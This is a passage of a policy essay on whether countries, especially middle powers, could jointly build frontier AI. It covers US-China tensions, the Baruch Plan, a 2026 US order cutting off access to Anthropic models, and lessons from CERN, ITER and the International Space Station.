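American export controls also conflict with a joint project. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, largely to slow China's military use of AI. A joint project would give Chinese engineers the use of these chips, whether in China or in a data centre elsewhere. The dispute was still unresolved when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). CNA's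 *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to the improved relationship. China also has reason to be cautious, because a project that ran on American chips would leave it dependent on a country that has already restricted its supply.

Both governments fear espionage. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI systems while he secretly worked with Chinese technology firms. A joint project would make such theft easier because engineers from both countries would work on the same systems.

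The two industries had few ties even before the chip controls. Chinese investors put $1.9 billion into American AI companies between 2000 and 2020, or 2.4% of the total disclosed investment, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Few companies or investors on either side would therefore lose money if the two countries stayed apart.

The two governments do talk about AI, though *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) reports that they had held no official talks on it since 2024, when they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. It also reports Altman's view that a deal between them to avoid losing control of AI would be easy and would fit on one page. At the Washington summit they agreed to something more modest. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments announcing a dialogue on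 the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for contacting each other about incidents.

Their statements since then have been mixed. At the start of October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). A day later the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance,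 2026) mentions a broader but vague agreement on "minimum guardrails".

These agreements concern accidents and weapons, and neither government agreed to build anything with the other. China's public position is more favorable to sharing. In *US urged to collaborate more in the field of AI* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, experts call on the United States to be more open and to cooperate more with developing countries, including China. The follower in the example would want the same. The experts may be sincere, but China would give up less by being open than the United States would.

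### The Baruch Plan

The leading country has once offered to share control of a powerful technology. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed joint control of atomic development to the United Nations.

A group of American officials and scientists, led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, had worked out the idea that March. They thought inspectors alone could never prevent cheating, because countries could use the same uranium and much of the same equipment for power stations or for bombs. They wanted an international authority to control the uranium and run the dangerous plants itself. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to negotiate, presented a revised plan on 14 June. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no country should be able to veto them. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls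 were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones, then arrange controls. The UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's approach on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union never agreed. It tested its own bomb in August 1949.

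The two sides could not agree on who should take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors, stop its own work and trust the Americans to give up their bombs later. Gromyko's plan required the Americans to disarm first and trust the Soviet Union to accept inspection. Soviet leaders also expected the United States and its friends to dominate an authority in which nobody had a veto. Historians disagree about whether better terms would have helped. Stalin had already ordered an urgent bomb programme, and his spies had supplied much of the American design, so he may have been unwilling to accept any plan that stopped him from catching up.

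American officials made the offer partly because many of them expected to lose their monopoly within years. A country gives up less by pooling if it expects its lead to be temporary, although a follower that expects to catch up also has less to gain. Trump's belief that the United States is far ahead makes a similar offer on AI less likely.

Brundage thinks AI might still go better than atomic energy did, because companies rather than armies developed it and only a few firms can make the equipment needed for advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that each type of goods under the main nuclear export rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Partners could therefore detect or stop a country that broke an agreement more easily than in 1946. This would help keep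 an agreement in place, but the leader would still have to want one.

### When rivals have cooperated

Rivals have sometimes pooled their research when an outside threat made working alone look worse. During the Second World War, American drug companies exchanged methods for making penicillin, with the government's assurance that competition law would not prevent it. In 1987, 14 American companies, including Intel and IBM, set up a research consortium called SEMATECH as Japanese chipmakers were overtaking them. The American government paid about half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million. The members worked together on manufacturing methods and equipment but still competed in designing and selling chips.

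American AI companies might do something similar if they thought China was about to overtake them. But that would produce a national project, and probably a faster race between the two countries.

Rival countries have also cooperated on projects that would not decide their rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union docked two spacecraft in orbit in 1975, while they kept nuclear missiles aimed at each other. Some AI safety research may be similar. Brundage proposed that companies test each other's models for weaknesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released, so neither had to hand over weights or training methods.

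Other safety research would be riskier to share, because a method that makes a model more reliable can also make it more useful to an army. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare areas of research by how far cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm. They consider verification and shared protocols the most suitable for cooperation. Verification means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, for example that a data centre is not secretly training a forbidden model. If American and Chinese researchers developed such methods together, both governments would have more reason to trust the results, and each could accept a little more risk in a later agreement.

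## Why is pooling hard for the countries that are behind?

Middle powers have the most to gain from building a model together. None of them has a lead to protect, few could afford frontier training alone for long, and they have little reason to fear each other's gains. But they find it hard to agree on where to build, who gets the contracts and how far to provoke Washington. Each can also get fairly good AI without a joint project, so an agreement may not seem worth the trouble.

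### The dependency dilemma

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the Oxford memo that the OECD essay condenses, describes a choice between dependency and weakness. If a country relies on American or Chinese models, the supplier or its government could cut off the service, copy the country's data, withhold the best capabilities or demand worse terms of trade. If the country limits its use of AI to avoid this, its companies, scientists and armed forces fall behind those with the best systems. The memo treats public services as especially exposed, because citizens can't switch to another tax office the way a company can switch suppliers.

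The choice is worse the more the best models outperform the rest. If a model from last year does nearly everything a hospital needs, the hospital loses little by going without the newest one. Dependence is also less risky for a country with three suppliers and an open model in reserve than for a country with one supplier. Abecassis and colleagues accept that open models may be good enough for many commercial uses today, but they expect the gap to grow. Much of the disagreement about joint projects is over whether they are right about this.

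### The cut-off of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check the nationality of users on shared cloud systems, so it switched both models off for everyone, though its older models kept working.

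American officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

Allies got no special treatment. NATO lost its access, and the British prime minister's office was told there was "zero chance" of the exemption it had requested, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had made Mythos available to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries, according to Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026). EU officials took their case to the White House because Anthropic could not restore their access.

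Fortune (2026) reported that the department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls four days later. It cites Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the government had spent the time making sure of Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Washington also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

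European politicians reacted strongly. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, treated the matter as one of national defence. The European Commission said that export controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called for cooperation on frontier AI and described Europe as an economic opportunity rather than a security risk (Newman, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council warned in a note that cut-offs of foreign services were becoming normal (*Dependence Day?*, 2026).

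The cut-off's effect on speeches is easier to show than its effect on policy. The Commission had published a package of laws on technological sovereignty nine days before the order. Britain had said in April that it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). The plan that probably became EFAI also predates the cut-off. The order most likely made such plans easier to defend in parliaments and finance ministries.

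The order lasted 18 days and affected American customers as much as foreign ones, so it was hardly an attempt to put pressure on Europe. That is only partly reassuring, because Britain still lost access over a dispute it had no part in, despite its friendship with the United States.

### Where to build, and who gets the money back

A joint training run needs one very large site, or a few, and every government would like to have it at home. Europe's fusion researchers had the same problem in the 1970s. A team finished designing JET, a large fusion experiment, in 1975, but ministers argued for two years before choosing Culham in England over Garching in Germany in October 1977. If costs grow as fast as the Centre for Future Generations estimates, a two-year delay would make a frontier model about twelve times as expensive.

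Demand for AI sites is just as strong. When the Commission asked in 2025 who might want to host a gigafactory, it received 76 proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. It can satisfy some of them by building seven gigafactories, but that spreads out the chips that a joint model would need in one place. Abecassis and colleagues propose fewer core facilities than there are members, so some governments would have to pay for a centre in another country.

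The best site for a joint project may also be hard to agree on politically. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the profits of data centres in different countries for *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. They found that how soon a site starts running matters most. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Finland and Canada do well, and Germany comes last because data centres there take longest to get running. Partners who cared only about results might therefore build in Finland, but Germany would probably pay the largest share of a European project, and its parliament would want something in return.

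Fair return, the expectation that members get back work in proportion to what they pay, has shaped European aerospace for decades, and it also shapes research and computing. When Britain rejoined the EU's research programme in 2024, it obtained a clause that compensates it if its scientists win much less than it pays in. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, divides its time by a similar rule. The EU paid half the cost and gets half the hours, and the partner countries share the rest according to their contributions. This is fair and easy to check, but training one large model would require each country to give up its hours to a project that might employ few of its people.

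### National companies and free-riders

Governments also protect the AI companies they already have. In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the makers of foundation models. The French company Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against strict rules.

The same instinct appeared after the cut-off. French leaders called for more support for Mistral, The Next Web reports, while Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. These proposals can conflict. A publicly funded joint laboratory would compete with Mistral for chips, researchers and government customers. The partners could make Mistral the lead developer instead, but then Polish and German taxpayers would pay to strengthen a French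 company and might reasonably ask for shares in it.

Countries that stay out of a joint project may still benefit from it. France supplied about €3 million worth of computing time for the language model BLOOM, which people anywhere could then download. Nobody minded at that price, but a frontier model would cost far more, so the temptation to let others pay would be much greater.

Suppose a model costs $10 billion and is worth $2 billion to each of ten countries. If all ten split the cost, each pays $1 billion and comes out $1 billion ahead. A country that stays out while the other nine pay and publish the model comes out $2 billion ahead. But every country can make the same calculation, and if only five remain, each pays $2 billion and gains nothing, so the project collapses. The members can prevent this by keeping the weights to themselves, but the project then loses the openness that attracts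 many researchers and voters to a public project.

EFAI has attracted seven states, so the risk of free-riding doesn't always put governments off. But it won't be clear whether they will contribute fully until they settle what each will pay.

### Slow money

Public budgets move slowly compared with AI. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time, and the next period starts in 2028, so money for a large new project before then has to come from other programmes or from national governments. The Commission took 17 months to go from announcing the gigafactory scheme to opening the bidding, although in November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues still expected five gigafactories to be delivering chips by 2027. Elon Musk's company xAI took roughly four months to install its first 100,000 chips in Memphis, about as many as one gigafactory would have.

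The sovereignty package of June 2026 has the same weakness. Nolan reports that it aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade, but that the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from. Procurement could give European suppliers steady customers. However, the proposal would require only about 10% of cloud contracts to meet a strong standard of European control, and member states would decide how to enforce the rules.

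Meanwhile, the gap is growing. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on data centres in 2026. They add that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one site Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

National data laws slow pooling further. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, counts rules that keep data inside a country among the most important sources of friction when allies work together on AI. Federated learning can keep the data in its own country, but lawyers in each country would still have to approve its use.

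### American chips and American pressure

A joint model would still run on American chips, as Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge, and their plan assumes that the United States will keep selling those chips. Europe also depends on foreign suppliers for much more than chips. Nolan reports that the EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside.

The United States has already come close to rationing chips to its allies. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule capping sales of advanced AI chips to most countries at about 50,000 each through 2027, or half a gigafactory's worth. The rule exempted ten of the 27 EU countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before companies had to comply. Had it stayed, EFAI founders Poland and Luxembourg would have been under the cap, while France, Germany, Italy, Finland and the Netherlands would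 have been exempt.

Governments have reason to think that Washington would punish policies it dislikes. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services that fell mainly on American companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In August he threatened to impose tariffs and limits on chip exports on countries that had such taxes or regulations. The competition economist Cristina Caffarra, whom Nolan cites, alleges that the Commission weakened its plans for buying European technology under American pressure.

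The US government might not retaliate against a joint model from a research laboratory with a tenth of Google's budget. But a project that began to take customers from American companies would get more attention. If the United States did retaliate, countries that rely on American troops or exports would probably give way first. Middle powers already disagree about how close to stay to the United States. Japan and Britain joined Pax Silica at once, while France at first opposed joining, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

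### Getting AI without building it

The simplest alternative to pooling is to buy access to frontier models and use them well. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that quickly puts good models into its factories and hospitals may gain more than one that spends the same money training a slightly worse model of its own.

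Buyers can try to make their access more secure. Forethought suggests that countries build data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access, use AI so widely that the companies would lose heavily by cutting them off, and buy shares in the companies. These measures would give the companies a reason to argue for their customers. But Anthropic already wanted to keep its foreign customers in June 2026, when an order forced it to disconnect them. The order also applied to foreigners wherever they were, so a data centre in Europe would not by itself have preserved European access.

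Some countries may accept the risk of depending on a superpower. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) discusses alignment with a superpower as one possible strategy. Alignment is quick and spares a country the cost of developing its own systems, and Chatham House considers it the most rational choice for some states that face serious security threats or have little technical capacity. However, it leaves them with few options if the superpower's priorities change.

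A country can also limit the damage any one supplier can cause. A February paper from Brookings (2026), another Washington think tank, calls this "managed interdependence", in which governments identify where they depend on others, buy from several suppliers, and insist on technical standards that let them switch. In June 2026, a hospital with such arrangements could have kept its service running by moving to one of Anthropic's older models or to another company's, with some loss of quality for 18 days.

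Governments would have more influence if they bought together. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence institute RUSI, proposes that Britain and Canada start by combining their expertise and standards. The September Brookings article rejects self-sufficiency as a goal and favours binding agreements under which middle powers buy from each other's companies, focusing on AI for industry. It argues that no middle power alone can match the United States or China, but that together they can keep a real choice of suppliers. Joint buying is easier than joint training because nobody has to agree on one model. But it conflicts with governments' preference for their own companies, since a French ministry that agrees to buy Canadian software may have to turn down Mistral.

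Somebody also has to organise the group. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) argues that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that Britain should help. Britain has a respected government institute for testing AI models, and Reuters says other countries are keen to learn from it. But Britain is outside the EU and is not among EFAI's founders, so it may find it easier to lead on security testing than on a shared model.

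Open-weight models offer a different kind of security, because nobody can switch off a copy that a country has already downloaded. The Tony Blair Institute argues that people pay too much attention to who builds the largest models and too little to who captures the economic value, and it recommends building on open models. Abecassis and colleagues object that some licences restrict use, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military purposes, and that governments may stop companies from publishing models once they become dangerous enough. Chatham House warns that reliance on Llama or China's DeepSeek may be another form of dependence. In an emergency, the licence matters less than the supply of new versions, because a country could keep the model it had but that model would become outdated.

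Finally, middle powers can trade on what others need from them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. According to Chatham House's February paper, cheap, reliable energy is another advantage. Winter-Levy finds that controlling such a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy propose a more cooperative version, in which democracies including the United States combine their sites, electricity, capital and supply chains to build data centres.

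Chokepoints are hard to use as threats. ASML's machines contain American parts, so the United States could retaliate against ASML. The Netherlands would also bear most of the losses from withholding the machines, while Italy and Canada would also benefit from restored access. Middle powers would need to agree beforehand on when to use their leverage and how to compensate whoever bears the losses, and reaching that agreement would involve several of the same problems as a joint project.

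### The case for owning a model

Supporters of a joint model reply that every alternative leaves the decision with someone else. Abecassis and colleagues call a multinational partnership the only practical way to reach the frontier, keep control and hold down the cost. They also think a jointly owned model would be harder to withhold than one controlled by a single country, because the owners would have different interests and some would object. Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) similarly argues for a public alternative that several countries build together.

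Leicht has been sceptical of joint projects to build advanced AI, and in *The Moonshot* he still lists ways they could prove unnecessary. But he thinks the evidence increasingly supports the bad case, in which frontier AI matters greatly and the United States is unreliable. He writes that a country that wants real independence in that case has to compete at the frontier, and he calls anything else "sovereignty theatre".

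In *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, Caffarra (2026) makes a different argument against the access bargains. She argues that Europe would deepen its dependence if it traded cheap energy, permits and industrial data for American models. Yet she also mocks the belief that frontier models are the core of all economic value. Someone can therefore reject the bargain with American companies without wanting a joint frontier model.

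A jointly owned model would give the partners some protection from a cutoff even if it ran on American chips. A government can cut off foreign access to a model in an afternoon, as the June order showed, but chips already installed abroad keep running. A chip embargo would take effect gradually as the hardware aged, giving the partners a few years to negotiate or find other suppliers. They could not keep up with the frontier for long, but their hospitals and ministries would not lose service overnight.

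A joint model could also be useful as a bargaining tool. Suppose the best American model is worth 100 a year to a country and the best open model is worth 70. The American supplier or its government can demand up to 30 in money or political concessions before the country is better off switching to the open model. A joint model worth 90 would reduce that to 10, so it could save the country up to 20 a year even if it kept using the American one. If the open model were worth 88 instead of 70, the joint model would save at most 2.

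### When a joint model would be worth the trouble

In an October paper for Carnegie, Winter-Levy argues that two things should decide a middle power's strategy. One is the speed of progress, and the other is this gap between the best systems and open or other cheap ones, which the paper calls the "frontier premium". Together they give four scenarios, called Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. A few companies have systems that others can't copy, the United States restricts access to them, and countries with something to trade do best.

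The same two variables help to judge a joint model.

| | Small gap between the best and cheap models | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Cheap models are good enough, so a joint frontier model adds little | A joint project has time to catch up, and success is worth a lot |
| Fast progress | Any model dates quickly, and quick adoption matters more than ownership | A joint model would be most valuable and hardest to build |

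The case for building together is strongest when countries are far behind but AI is progressing slowly enough for them to catch up. Supporters usually base their argument on countries being far behind while progress is fast, because the need is greatest then. But a two-year dispute over where to build would also do the most harm in those conditions.

Nobody knows which future is coming. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four more possible futures and stresses that the structure of the AI market isn't settled. In one of them, costs fall so far that models become like generic medicines, and no country gains much power by controlling them.

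Winter-Levy and the Oxford memo respond to uncertainty with different advice. Winter-Levy recommends steps that would help in several futures, above all finding chokepoints. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a joint project is also a hedge, because even if it missed the frontier it would leave behind skilled researchers, good data and useful data centres. That is true, but governments could get much of this from a cheaper programme that never attempted a frontier model. The cheaper programme could not, however, give them a strong model of their own to use if the Americans closed access again, this time for longer than 18 days.

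## What do CERN, ITER and the International Space Station show?

Governments quarrelled over sites, contracts and national companies at CERN, ITER and the International Space Station, and still managed to work together on all three. The same kinds of quarrels now slow plans for joint AI projects. But none of the earlier projects offered its members anything like the money or military advantage that a frontier model might, which explains much of why governments could agree on them.

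### CERN

CERN's machines accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and collide them so that physicists can study what matter consists of. Kowarski (1961), in *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN*, describes how, after the Second World War, physicists who wanted equipment that no single European government was willing to buy joined with politicians who wanted a visible project that Europeans could do together. According to CERN's *Where did it all begin?*, the founders also hoped to stop scientists leaving for the United States.

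Nuclear physics was the obvious field for CERN. Governments would fund atomic energy, but they also wanted to keep it secret. Kowarski, one of CERN's first senior staff, explains that the founders chose high-energy physics because it was close enough to atomic energy for its successes to help national programmes, but far enough from uranium fission that nobody had to reveal a secret.

This suited the Americans too. In *I. I. Rabi and the Birth of CERN*, Krige (2004) argues that the laboratory advanced American scientific and foreign policy aims as well as European ones. The American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed regional laboratories at a UNESCO conference in Florence in June 1950. In Physics Today's *CERN's early history revisited*, Krige adds that Rabi wanted to bring West German physics back into Europe and to signal that the US government would disapprove of a laboratory with a research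 reactor, which would have had to exclude Germany.

CERN was never a way for countries to share the most valuable technology of its day. A close equivalent in AI would work on a related technology, such as models for weather or materials, rather than frontier models themselves.

CERN's founders kept the first commitment small. Pierre Auger, who ran UNESCO's science department, picked expert consultants himself instead of asking governments to send representatives. In 1951 the consultants proposed a provisional organisation that would spend 12 to 18 months and at most $250,000 on plans, which every member could use freely. Eleven governments signed up in February 1952, and because the sum was so small, enough of them ratified the agreement for it to take effect within three months. The consultants also suggested building two accelerators, a fairly conventional one to get Europeans working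 together soon and another to rival any in the world. The first estimate of the cost over seven years was 120 million Swiss francs, or about $27 million.

The choice of site took only eight months, with Geneva beating Copenhagen, Arnhem and a suburb of Paris in October 1952. Copenhagen kept the theoretical work for the first few years. Geneva's voters approved the plan in a referendum in June 1953, according to CERN's *1954*. Twelve states signed the founding convention, which took effect in September 1954. The larger accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, started up in November 1959, more than nine years after Rabi's speech.

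CERN also had help from the United States, which was ahead in the field. In 1952 physicists at Brookhaven National Laboratory there invented a better way to keep a beam of particles narrow. They shared it with the Europeans, who redesigned their large accelerator around it. For a few months, until Brookhaven's own version started, it was the most powerful accelerator in the world. The Americans lost some prestige by helping, but no money or security. An AI company that found an equally large improvement in training would almost certainly keep it secret.

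CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) commits the laboratory to publishing its results and to having "no concern with work for military requirements". Each member state has one vote and contributes according to its average national income over three years, although the members can agree to cap any state's share. A state that joins late must pay towards equipment the others have already bought, which reduces their contributions. This rule removes much of the incentive to wait and let others pay first. The rule would work less well in AI, since a newcomer could reasonably object to paying for chips that were already obsolete.

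CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members. They are contributing 1.23 billion Swiss francs (about $1.5 billion) in 2026, according to CERN. Germany pays 20% of that, Britain 15% and France 13%. Estonia pays 0.17% but has the same vote as Germany. Germany can accept this partly because CERN has no profits to divide. But members track the contracts their companies win, and CERN's *Annual Procurement Report 2025* presents meeting the laboratory's target for industrial return as one of the year's main achievements.

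CERN is cheap by the standards of AI. Alphabet planned to spend as much every three days in 2026 as CERN's members contribute in the whole year. A year of those contributions would have paid for a frontier training run at late-2025 prices, but according to the OECD essay, a run is expected to cost several billion dollars within a few years, which is more than they would cover.

Even CERN finds it hard to raise large new sums. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, reports that the scientific case for its next collider is settled but the funding is not. In May the member states asked CERN's management to seek political support and money so that they could decide on the collider by 2028 (Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026)). Physicists can wait because the particles they study will not change, but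 an AI laboratory that waited two years for its next machine would fall a long way behind.

### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Cadarache in southern France. Its designers want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, to show that fusion could one day supply electricity. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion project to Ronald Reagan in 1985, and the Soviet Union, the United States, Europe and Japan began designing one together in 1988. The United States left in the late 1990s over the cost and returned in 2003. China and South Korea joined that year, and India in 2005.

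By then the partners had spent a year and a half arguing over the site. The European Union wanted Cadarache in France, and Japan wanted Rokkasho, in the north of its main island. China and Russia supported France, while the United States and South Korea supported Japan. Japan gave way in June 2005 in return for a fifth of the staff posts, the right to nominate the first director, and European help in paying for fusion research facilities in Japan. Europe also took on five elevenths of the construction cost, while the other six members pay one eleventh each.

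Partners in an AI project could make a similar bargain. If Finland got the data centre, Germany might get the research institute and France the director's post. Compensating the countries that don't get the data centre would cost money, but much less than a long delay.

ITER's members signed their agreement in November 2006. They supply about 90% of the project as finished parts instead of money, because each government wanted its own industry to learn to make them. They therefore split even single components among themselves. Europe and South Korea share the work on the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel. Six of the seven members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets. The central organisation in France has to make all the parts fit together, but it doesn't control the national agencies that order them.

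The project's results have been poor, as its successive plans show. The cost figures are approximate because each member pays for its parts at its own prices.

| Year of plan | Expected start of operation | Approximate construction cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | €5 billion |
| 2010 | 2019 | €15 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | €20 billion |
| 2024 | 2034 | €25 billion |

Under the 2024 plan, ITER will begin experiments with its full fusion fuel in 2039. The pandemic and faulty parts both contributed to the latest delay. The edges of some sectors of the reactor vessel didn't match well enough to weld, and cooling pipes had cracked. Europe's first joint rocket, in the 1960s, had similar trouble with divided work. Britain built the first stage, France the second and Germany the third, and the rocket never put a satellite into orbit.

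ITER's hardest technical problem has been building parts that nobody had ever made. An AI project would avoid this because chips and servers are standard products. xAI, for example, installed 100,000 chips in about four months. ITER is therefore weak evidence that a joint AI project would take decades.

ITER is better evidence about contributions in kind. The governments behind EFAI are mainly offering time on their own supercomputers, which keeps the spending in their own countries, as ITER's arrangement does. But a developer can't easily combine machines in seven countries for one large training run. If the governments contributed cash, the laboratory could buy a single large machine, but most of them would be paying for hardware in another country.

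### The International Space Station

The United States led the space station project and paid for most of it. President Reagan ordered the station in 1984, and Europe, Japan and Canada formally joined in 1988. Costs rose before any part of the station had reached orbit, and in June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling the programme.

In 1993 the Clinton administration invited Russia to join the space station project. The Soviet Union had collapsed two years earlier, and Russia had long experience of running space stations but little money. American officials also worried that unpaid Russian rocket engineers would go to work on other countries' missiles. Fifteen governments signed the current agreement in January 1998, the first module was launched that November, and astronauts have lived on the station since November 2000.

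Russia joined the International Space Station only once it had stopped being a serious rival to the United States, which wanted Russia's skills and wanted to keep them away from others. China's position in AI today is very different.

The partners barter where they can instead of paying each other. Europe built two connecting modules for NASA, and in return the American space shuttle launched Europe's laboratory, Columbus. Europe then covered its share of the running costs with five cargo flights and later with the propulsion module for NASA's Orion capsule. Canada supplied a robotic arm and gets 2.3% of the research time outside the Russian part of the station, while Europe gets 8.3%, Japan 12.8% and NASA the rest. Governments like barter because they spend the money at their own companies, which satisfies the demand for fair return without anyone having to calculate it for each contract.

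AI partners could barter too, exchanging electricity or computing time for data and research staff. But terms would be hard to agree on, since nobody knows what a good dataset or training method is worth until they have used it. A partner that holds something irreplaceable can also raise its price. Between 2011 and 2020, NASA had no spacecraft of its own to carry astronauts, and Russia eventually charged it about $90 million a seat. A joint AI project that ran on American chips would be exposed to similar price increases.

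Mutual dependence has also kept the station going. The Russian part has the main engines that keep it in orbit, while the American part supplies most of the electricity. The partners kept working together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. ITER also kept Russia as a member, which was making parts that the others couldn't quickly replace. CERN, where Russia was not a member and supplied nothing so essential, ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024.

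This kind of dependence would be hard to build into an AI project. Half a space station is useless, but a partner with a copy of a model's weights can run the whole model without the others and would need them only to build the next one.

China has never taken part in the International Space Station. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China without special approval, mainly for fear of espionage. China completed its own station, Tiangong, in 2022. Excluding China may have protected some American technology, but it didn't keep China out of orbit. Similarly, a Western AI project that left China out would still have a Chinese competitor.

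### What the three projects had in common

Four conditions helped each of the projects.

| Condition | CERN | ITER | Space station | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No profit expected soon | Yes | Yes; commercial fusion was decades away | Largely | No |
| No country wanted to pay alone | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 1993 | True of most middle powers, false of the United States and China |
| Partners could share the results | Yes; CERN publishes them | Yes, among members | Mostly | Some research, but the leading companies keep their best weights and methods private |
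| Leaders wanted a symbol of unity | Post-war Europe | The end of the Cold War | The end of the Cold War | Partly in Europe, hardly at all between the United States and China |

The condition about cost concerns what a country is willing to pay. Britain or France could have found $27 million over seven years for an accelerator, but Kowarski says they lacked the willingness. Even the richest country can lose interest in paying for such a machine. The United States began building a huge collider, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). CERN was planning a similar machine for far less money, so American physicists could go there instead.

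Middle powers are in much the same position with frontier AI. Germany or Japan could pay for a training run, but neither is keen to while it can rent an American model. The United States, as the leader, is in a different position. It gave up its collider because it stood to lose mainly prestige, and it has no comparable reason to give up frontier AI.

CERN's founders were all Western or neutral countries, apart from Yugoslavia, which soon left. UNESCO had invited all its European members to the founding conference, but the Eastern European countries didn't reply. The Soviet Union and its allies set up their own joint institute at Dubna, near Moscow, in 1956. This history makes CERN a reasonable precedent for a project among friendly middle powers, but a poor one for a project that includes both the United States and China.

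### Would a CERN for AI work?

Frazier, an American law professor, argues in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024) that CERN's origins make a CERN for AI unlikely to work. The body he has in mind would study the risks of AI rather than build frontier models. He wants countries to pool money, data and compute for this research, but thinks a panel like the IPCC, which reviews climate research for governments, is more realistic than a central laboratory.

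His first reason is that CERN's founders were a small group of neighbours with similar values, who acted when enthusiasm for international institutions was at its height. He expects an AI body to need many more countries, and companies as well, at a time when governments trust each other less. This is a good objection to a body that studies risks, because the countries it leaves out may not believe its findings. But a project to build a model doesn't need such wide membership. Seven countries founded EFAI, fewer than the twelve that founded CERN.

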